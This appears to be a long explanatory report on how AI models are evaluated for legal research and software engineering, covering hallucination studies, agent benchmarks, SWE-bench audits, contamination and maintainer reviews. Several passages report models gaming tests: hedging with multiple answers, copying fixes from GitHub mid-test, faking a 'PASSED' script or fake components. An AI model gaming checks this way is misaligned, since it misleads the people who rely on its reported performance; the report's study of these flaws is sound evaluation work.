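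A real client might write only that the trailers have died, the manufacturer is bankrupt and the company wants to stop paying. Suppose it turned out that the leasing company had supplied the trailers from its own stock:

| Who supplied the trailers | Type of lease | Is the leasing company responsible? | Can the haulier stop paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, at the haulier's choice | Finance lease | No | No |
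| The leasing company, from its own stock | Ordinary lease | Probably, because the law implies a warranty unless the lease excludes it | Unclear, as it depends on whether a court enforces the payment clause |

A careful lawyer would ask who chose and supplied the trailers and ask to see both contracts before advising. A model that assumed a finance lease could write a well-sourced answer that was wrong for this client. The benchmark can't detect that mistake because its question states all the facts.

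### Commercial research tools and false premises

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic test of AI legal research products, which lawyers were already using. These products search a legal database and give the results to a model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis had advertised its citations as "100% hallucination-free".

The Stanford-led team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that nobody could accuse the researchers of picking questions the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as questions on which federal courts disagree, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 had a false premise, such as that a pedestrian could commit theft by absorbing sunlight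 that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

The researchers marked the answers by hand in two steps. Any factual error made an answer incorrect, while a partial answer with no errors counted as correct. They then checked the sources behind each correct answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. If a question had a false premise, the ideal response pointed out the mistake, but a tool also got credit if it refused to answer because it had found no relevant sources.

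| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, matters because a tool can lower its overall hallucination rate by answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall rate as Lexis+ AI, but nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or cited the wrong source. It searches only a collection of practical guides, so it often could not answer.

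Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4. If so, a model that had passed the bar exam gave a false or wrongly sourced answer a third of the time, even with a large legal database to search. GPT-4 without a database did worse. The questions deliberately included known weak points, so these are not error rates for everyday use. But trick questions don't explain the result, because the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and often hallucinated on general research questions.

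Many of the errors involved real cases. One Westlaw answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Several other answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases because the link works and the lawyer has to read the decision to find the problem.

A fourth marker, who had not discussed the work with the other three, gave 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers the same overall label as they had. No lawyers answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether the tools were worse than a junior associate. The products have also changed since 2024.

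### Invented citations in court filings

Some of these errors reach the courts. In 2023, a judge sanctioned a New York lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By October 2025, according to Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, there were over 370 reported instances worldwide of AI-assisted court submissions with invented citations or incorrect legal analysis.

The count of 370 proves that such failures happen in real use and that the lawyer's own check doesn't always stop them. It doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. The rate would be about one in 270 if there were 100,000 AI-assisted filings, and one in 2,700 if there were a million. The true number of failures is also higher than the count, since an error is reported only if a judge or an opponent notices it. A rise in the count could mean only that more lawyers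 use AI or that more judges check.

### AI products against practising lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has published two comparisons of AI tools with lawyers. The first, in February 2025, covered products from four vendors and tasks such as summarising documents and building a chronology. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that the lawyers outperformed the AI tools on editing contracts and on research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. The AI tools did better in easy cases and worse in complex ones.

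The second report covered legal research. Large law firms contributed 200 questions with ideal answers. Lawyers from one US firm answered the questions and were allowed to use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the anonymised answers. Accuracy was worth 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%. ChatGPT and three legal products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

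This is evidence that AI could match lawyers on short research questions by mid-2025. However, the test left out some of the difficulty of legal research. The instructions specified which jurisdiction's law to search, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Mondaq's *README Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* objected that most of the questions seemed to be direct, with a single answer. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, and Vals AI thinks they lost marks for this when the firms' ideal answers included more detail.

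One question named the wrong jurisdiction by accident. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the correct law. Unfortunately, Vals AI dropped the question, which was the closest the study came to testing how they would handle a client's mistake.

Some of the detailed figures are hard to reconcile. The report has the AI products ahead on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points where they won, and behind by an average of 9 where they lost. Simple averages would then give a lead of

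0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

but the overall scores differ by only 5 to 9. Vals AI must have calculated the two sets of figures differently, and the overall scores are the safer ones to use.

Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A vendor with poor results has more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform in general. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

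### Law students with and without AI

A lawyer will usually work with a model rather than hand the job over to it. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues tested this way of working in a randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They recruited 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan for six tasks developed with working lawyers (Law Quadrangle, 2025), including an email to a client, a contract, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a product that searches legal sources. That gives about 42 pieces of work for each task under each condition.

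Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. In an earlier trial with GPT-4, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found large and consistent gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. GPT-4 had already passed the bar exam, but that result was a poor guide to how much it would improve a law student's written work.

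The students did better than the members of the public in the Oxford trial, whose decisions did not improve with a chatbot's help. One likely reason is that a law student can judge a legal answer more easily than a layperson can judge a list of diseases. The students also worked from prepared assignments, so they didn't have to interview a client.

A second Minnesota trial, with about 100 students, found no sign that relying on AI early in a project weakened their grasp of the law later. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Neither trial involved experienced lawyers, who have less to gain from help with the basics but may be better at spotting a model's errors.

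### Research agents and all-or-nothing marking

Newer tests use agents, which are models that can run searches, open documents and decide what to do next. Drozdov and colleagues at Vals AI paid 15 attorneys to write and review 413 research questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and came with a list of criteria, typically nine. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations are accurate.

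Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the study, passed 42.9% of the questions but earned 85.4% of the available points. On the trailer question, five models got full marks. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but failed because it cited no authority, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed one criterion.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7% of the questions without its research tools, when it had to answer from memory as a bar candidate does. Every model also did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that disagree. The models passed 20.4% of these questions, compared with 29.9% of the rest.

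Scores have risen since. By 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8% on the 208 questions of the private test set, according to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Three other models each answered one fewer question correctly.

These scores depend heavily on how strict the marking is. Models passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Vals AI defends the rule by arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it may seem sound. This argument is persuasive if a client will act directly on the answer, but a partner who reviews every draft might accept one that needs a single correction. However, about 41% of the failures missed a point that the question writers considered central. No lawyers took the test under the same rule, so their pass rate is unknown.

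### Agents with a matter's files

In other tests, the agent receives the files of a whole legal matter. Mercor, which sells expert-written training data to AI developers, built one of these, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), with help from the software companies Box and Harvey. To create the files, lawyers, bankers and consultants acted out projects for five to ten days, writing the emails, drafts and spreadsheets that such work produces. The legal part has 160 tasks in 12 matters, which average 161 files each. The lawyers estimated that a task would take 2.4 hours.

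In one task, the agent must work out the maximum liability of two companies after an incident at sea by combining a summary of the claims, a survey of the ship and the Oil Pollution Act. To pass, it must give the exact figure for each company (one is $56,709,300) and conclude that the two are equally liable.

In January 2026, the best model passed 25.9% of the legal tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, which covers models from autumn 2026, ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 73.4%. Another Mercor page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, gives the same model 67.9%, presumably under a different setup. Either figure is more than double the January score, less than a year later.

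Some of this improvement may not come from greater legal skill. In February, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported that a modest open model rose to the top in corporate law after training on almost 2,000 of Mercor's cases. Training on cases from the company that wrote the test can help even if none of them appear in it, just as a revision course written by the examiners would help a student.

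Models had also been raising their scores by giving several answers at once. The marking only checked whether the right answer appeared, so an agent that gave two figures could pass if one was correct. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercor changed the marking in September to give no credit for this. Mercor also rewrote tasks so that each has a single correct answer, with some of the necessary details in emails or old documents. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its attempts. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although both did considerably better when they searched.

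This tests whether an agent looks for information, but not whether it notices a missing document, because Mercor makes sure the files contain everything needed. For example, an agent loses no points if it never asks whether someone amended the lease.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has built a benchmark of legal work that involves files. Two organisations have run its 120 private tasks on current models. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but passing 27.1% of the tasks. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so a small error rate produces a large gap between the two scores, as with the early lists of possible diagnoses. If each task had 35 independent criteria, the pass rate would be 0.963^35, or about 27%.

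The other run, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, uses different judging models and gives no credit for a task if the work contains a serious false statement about the source documents.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Serious false statements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
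| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is well behind the two Muse models in the first run but ahead of them in the second, probably because it makes so few false statements. A version for lawyers, Astra for Law 6.2, did best in the second run, with 20.8%. Nine models appear both in the Vals AI table and among Artificial Analysis' 15 highest entries, and their rankings in the two have a correlation of about 0.6. This is close to what Kim and Yoon found between MedQA and clinical tasks, even though the two legal runs used the same tasks. The comparison is rough, because Kim and Yoon's models varied more in strength and the two legal runs also used different agent software.

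Rankings differ even more between legal benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra is first on Mercor's corporate-law tasks and 36th of 91 on Vals AI's research questions. A law firm can't safely assume that the model that is best at calculating a liability from a folder of documents is also best at finding case law.

### When competent lawyers disagree

Marking legal work is difficult because good lawyers disagree about what a good answer contains. When three attorneys marked the same 341 criteria for Drozdov's team, they agreed 83.4% of the time on average. The model that now does the marking agreed with the attorneys' majority view 87.4% of the time, so it is about as reliable as another attorney, but it differed from the majority on roughly one criterion in eight.

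Those were questions on which the authors expected agreement. Drozdov and colleagues left out work that involves strategy, client counselling or judgement under uncertainty, because it has no single correct answer. The same is often true of advice on unsettled law. Mercor's rule against giving several answers suits a task with one right figure, but when two federal courts disagree, a lawyer who gives only one answer may be misleading the client. Bennett and colleagues accept that a noncommittal answer is arguably correct when the necessary information is missing.

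Lawyers may judge the quality of documents more reliably by comparing two at a time than by using a checklist. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 tasks from another Harvey benchmark. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 was given different prompts to produce documents at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 when the lawyers compared documents and 0.150 when they used a checklist. Comparing also took less than half the time.

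The difference is smaller for single judgements. A single comparison favoured the intended document 66.9% of the time and a single checklist 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so much of the advantage comes from combining many comparisons. The "correct" order is also only the order that the prompts were meant to produce. If a prompt for a better memo mainly made it more polished, the lawyers may have been rewarding polish, which would rightly not have counted on a checklist. The better of two memos may also still be wrong, which limits how useful comparisons are to a law firm.

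### Why the files are invented

Real client files would make a better test, but lawyers can't publish them because they have a duty of confidentiality. In the United States, disclosing a privileged document can also make the client lose the right to keep it out of court. Hospitals can remove names from patient records before researchers use them, but merger files are harder to anonymize because the price, dates and terms may identify the companies, and the lawyer needs those details to do the work.

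Public tests therefore rely on substitutes. The research questions from Drozdov's team are hypothetical, and 22 of Mercor's 33 projects across its three professions involve only fictional organisations. The people who invent a file know what the task will be, so the file probably contains fewer irrelevant papers and unexplained gaps than a real one. A law firm could test models privately on its closed cases and publish only the scores, as Alaa's team proposed for hospitals, but outsiders would have to trust the firm's marking.

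### Bar scores and legal work

No published study appears to have directly correlated models' scores on bar questions with their results on legal work. Magesh and colleagues included 20 bar-preparation questions in their test, but they did not check whether results on those questions predicted results on the others, and four systems would have been too few to tell. The available comparisons are indirect, such as comparing GPT-4's pass on the bar exam with its small effect on the quality of students' work.

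The missing study, which would compare how models rank on bar questions and on legal research, would be fairly cheap. Vals AI has already scored 91 models on legal research, from 0% to 55.8%, so someone could give the same models a recent set of bar questions. The strongest 20 models would need a separate comparison, since law firms are choosing among them.

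## Software tests built from real repositories

Lawyers have to invent case files for tests because real ones are confidential, but much software work is public. Open-source projects publish their code, every change to it, users' bug reports and developers' discussions. Test-builders can therefore use real cases with the original records. Several well-known benchmarks do this, though many of their tasks turned out to be bad tests.

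Earlier coding tests were closer to exams. HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 short handwritten problems, each describing one small function. A program checks the model's version by running it on sample inputs. The model doesn't have to navigate code that other people wrote.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects written in the programming language Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the procedure:

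1. The test-builders choose an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have already resolved. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, which searched its database for a user even when nobody had supplied a username.
2. They restore the code to the way it was just before the fix.
3. The model reads the issue, explores the code and produces a patch, which is a set of edits. In the Django case, the developers' own patch added two lines that stop the login early if the username or password is missing.
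4. A program runs the project's tests, which the model hasn't seen, on the edited code. Tests that failed before the real fix must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The model gets no credit if even one fails.

The hidden tests are the weak point because developers wrote them to check one particular fix, often after discussions that the model can't see. In one task, a user reports that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called "copy". The developers had decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning in their exact words, which don't appear in the user's report. A programmer who made the setting work instead would fail the test.

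OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024, with three developers reviewing each task. They flagged potentially unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks and unclear issue descriptions in 38.3%. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3%. It chose 500 of the rest as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original tasks. The new set was somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so faulty tasks had caused some of the earlier failures.

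### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

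That percentage applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. As a share of the whole benchmark, the faulty tasks come to

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks, and 82 / 500 ≈ 16%

The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't be impossible to pass, but some may be too easy. An audit of the tasks that a model fails will mostly find errors that lower scores.

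In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too strict about how the programmer solved the problem. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include certain information in its diagrams. The hidden tests reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One set covers three bugs that the developers fixed together in a mathematics library, but the task describes only one. The other seven tasks had various other faults.

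If no model could fairly solve any of the 82 tasks, the highest fair score on the 500-task benchmark would be about 84%, and the best models were already within three points of that. But models were passing some tasks they should have failed, including 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

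### How the auditors showed contamination

GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests that its memory of Django helped it pass one such task. The hidden tests for this change to Django require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1 and decided to include it.

OpenAI then looked for contamination across the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the real fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to elicit details of the task. A judging model rated how much task information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

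All three models could reproduce known fixes. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the two lines the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from an astronomy library. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's reference code, described the issue and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

This is more direct evidence than the text search OpenAI ran for the bar exam, because it shows what a model has retained. But OpenAI published only examples, not the share of the 500 tasks that each model could reproduce, so the effect on scores is unknown. A model that can't recite a fix may still have seen it. Some of this knowledge is legitimate, since later versions of Django contain these fixes and a developer who knew Django well might remember `edit_only` too. But general familiarity with open-source code probably doesn't fully explain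 the models' recall. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro and its defences

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to resist contamination. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) took 1,589 of its 1,865 tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. They published 731 of these tasks and held back 858 to check later whether models had become too closely fitted to the published ones. The other 276 tasks come from private code that Scale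 AI bought from start-ups.

A licence is a fairly weak defence against contamination because it doesn't stop anyone from downloading code. Still, when OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

To make the hidden tests fairer, Deng and colleagues also added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names that the tests rely on. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. The researchers attribute the difference to tests that reject valid alternatives. The additions make the grading fairer, but they also make decisions that a developer would normally have to make, so the tasks become more like exam questions.

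All six models that the paper tested on both public and private code did worse on the private code:

| Model | Public code | Private code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The order changed only a little, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Contamination of the public tasks could explain the gap, or the start-ups' code may be harder to work with. The public runs were limited to $2 of spending per task. If the private runs had no such limit, the real gap is larger than the table shows.

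OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort in the runs with the $2 limit. Without that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% in Deng's paper. From that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

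### A score of 80.3% with 30% of the tasks broken

OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews examined them. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* described one faulty task whose instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two.

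*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The two results are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that can be passed too easily.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least

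80.3 − 70 = 10.3 points

from broken tasks, or about 75 of the 731. The real number is probably higher, because no model is likely to solve every sound task. One that solved 90% of them would earn 63 points that way and would need another 17.3 from broken tasks, which means passing more than half of them.

Weak tests are one explanation, since an incomplete patch can pass them. But neither of OpenAI's reviews found enough weak tests to account for all of these passes:

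| Review | Broken tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks | Tasks with weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 34.1% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

(All figures are shares of the 731 tasks. The last column counts tasks where weak tests were the main fault, so others may have had weak tests as well.)

Some of the other passes may be legitimate. If a test requires a particular function name, a model may choose that name by following the project's naming habits. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks broken. Or the model may have remembered the fix from its training data.

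It may also have copied the fix during the test. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had found the solutions in the projects' records of past changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the developers' solution from GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, in 351 of the tasks it solved. After the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 points, more than the 10.3 that need explaining. However, the paper doesn't identify the model as the one that scored 80.3%, and some of the 114 tasks were presumably sound.

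### Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model can properly solve 80 of 100 tasks. Overly strict tests reject 15 of its correct patches, while weak tests and remembered fixes let it pass 15 tasks it can't properly solve. It still scores 80, but nearly a fifth of its passes are undeserved.

The best breakdown of faulty tasks comes from Scale AI's own repair of the benchmark with Reflection AI. Engineers spent 404 hours on the 731 public tasks, repairing 391 and dropping 89.

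| Main fault | Effect on scores | Tasks repaired or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the grading software or set-up | Lower | 247 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | Lower | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lower | 15 |
| Tests are too weak | Higher | 34 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | Higher | 22 |
| Other | Unclear | 21 |

The 480 tasks make up two-thirds of the benchmark, well above OpenAI's estimate, but not all of them were necessarily broken. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection.

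One task with an unstated requirement is to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, following the instructions produces "Sample.app", but the hidden test requires "Sample". In another project, which needed a cache to store data for quick reuse, the tests were too lenient. They checked only how the cache handled errors, so one that never returned any data would have passed.

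The researchers corrected instructions but didn't change a hidden test to fit them, because that would have changed what the task measured. For each corrected instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new text alone. They kept the correction only if that patch passed.

They also cut off the models' internet access and ran the tests on a clean copy of the code. Previously, a program that fixed nothing could get full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". Some models had also created fake versions of missing software components, which worked on the copy they had used but not on the clean one.

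On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%, so flaws in the benchmark probably caused most of the strongest models' failures on the old version. The researchers examined 27 instruction repairs. Eighteen were in tasks that every system had previously failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. But the fixes were public before developers trained these models. Blocking the internet prevents copying during the test but doesn't remove what a model memorized in training, so nobody knows how much of the 99.4% comes from memorization.

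### Private, newly dated and purpose-written tasks

One defence against contamination is to use code that has never been public. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and took tasks from their engineers' work in areas such as billing and tax. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's own agent software, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The test has only ten tasks, though, and repeating them many times doesn't show how a model would do on other tasks. Outsiders also can't inspect the private tasks for faults like those auditors found in the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

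Other benchmarks, such as SWE-rebench, keep collecting new issues and test a model only on those created after its training data ends. The January 2026 exam provided the same control for the Spanish medical questions, with the same drawback for models trained later. Using new issues also doesn't make the grading fairer if the hidden tests still come from the original developers, and a model with internet access may be able to look up a recent fix as easily as an old one.

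Purpose-written tasks can deal with both problems. Engineers wrote the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, for projects they know. For each task, an engineer describes a change that a real team might want, writes a solution that has never been public, and sets the grading criteria. A typical request is 148 words long and requires changing 471 lines of code. The grading program must give the engineer's solution full marks and the untouched code zero. For 35 tasks it must also accept a different correct solution, and for 30 it must reject a patch that cheats. Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 tasks private.

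That takes a lot of skilled labour, and the requests are partly invented. The rules also forbid tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the project's files, so, like Mercor's legal files, they can't show whether a model would notice that something is missing. The researchers chose the final tasks because current models found them hard. The best score, 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, is therefore no guide to how much ordinary programming it could do. (It's also an average that includes partial credit. Only 26.6% of its attempts earned full marks.)

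### What replaced SWE-bench by late 2026

No single benchmark has become the standard. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists four successive tests of code-writing since May 2026. The index began with a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, then switched to DeepSWE, a set of 113 purpose-written tasks, in June, to FrontierCode 1.1 in October, and to FrontierCode 2.0 in November. It also includes Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out technical tasks by typing commands, and a set of questions about how existing code works. OpenAI's launch page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 among its results.

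The first switch raised OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 on the index, moving it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, at 73, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the SWE-bench Pro part, against 64 to 84 on the other parts. Its rivals' copying may have made GPT-5.5 look worse than it was.

FrontierCode 2.0 combines real and purpose-written work. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading reflects whether a maintainer would accept the patch. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differs from the public fix in 80% of the tasks, so a model that recited the public version might not get full marks. Artificial Analysis allows internet access when it runs the test but gives no credit to a model that looks up the original fix. In Cognition's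 own results, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

The same two models lead on ExpertCrowd-SWE and DeepSWE, but the other models' standings differ more between the two tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash were within a point of the leaders on DeepSWE in October, yet they score 32.5% and 40.0% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, far behind Claude Opus 5.5.

The newer tests also differ on whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 is better. Fable is ahead on Specific Labs' private code and on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee for the research group Epoch AI, also reports Fable ahead by 167 to 164 on an index that combines several software benchmarks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra leads by 17 points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Differences in the tests' agent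 software probably don't explain such a large reversal. When Dan and colleagues ran three other models with three different sets of agent software, the choice of software changed two models' scores by less than two points and the third's by 7.5.

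## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Most of these benchmarks count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests. In a real project, a patch is merged only if a maintainer, one of the developers responsible for the code, agrees to it. Maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test because they also care about things that tests can't easily check, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

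### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) reported how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Epoch AI had already run five models on them, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

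The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, a random half of those the projects had merged for these issues. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work.

METR made allowances for the models by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers not to penalise a patch for lacking new tests. But the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on the old code.

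The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Maintainers evidently differ in what they accept, or their standards have changed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. About 57% of the AI attempts had passed the tests, so the maintainers must have accepted a little under 40% of the passing patches.

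The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that reviewer's strictness.

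The comparison with human developers is also uneven, because they can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR says better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code or having poor code quality. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a substantial share of the rejections were for basic functional errors, which the tests were too weak to catch. Rejections for poor code quality don't show the same weakness, because the tests were never meant to measure it.

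The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

Such differences can change which model looks best. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

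| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

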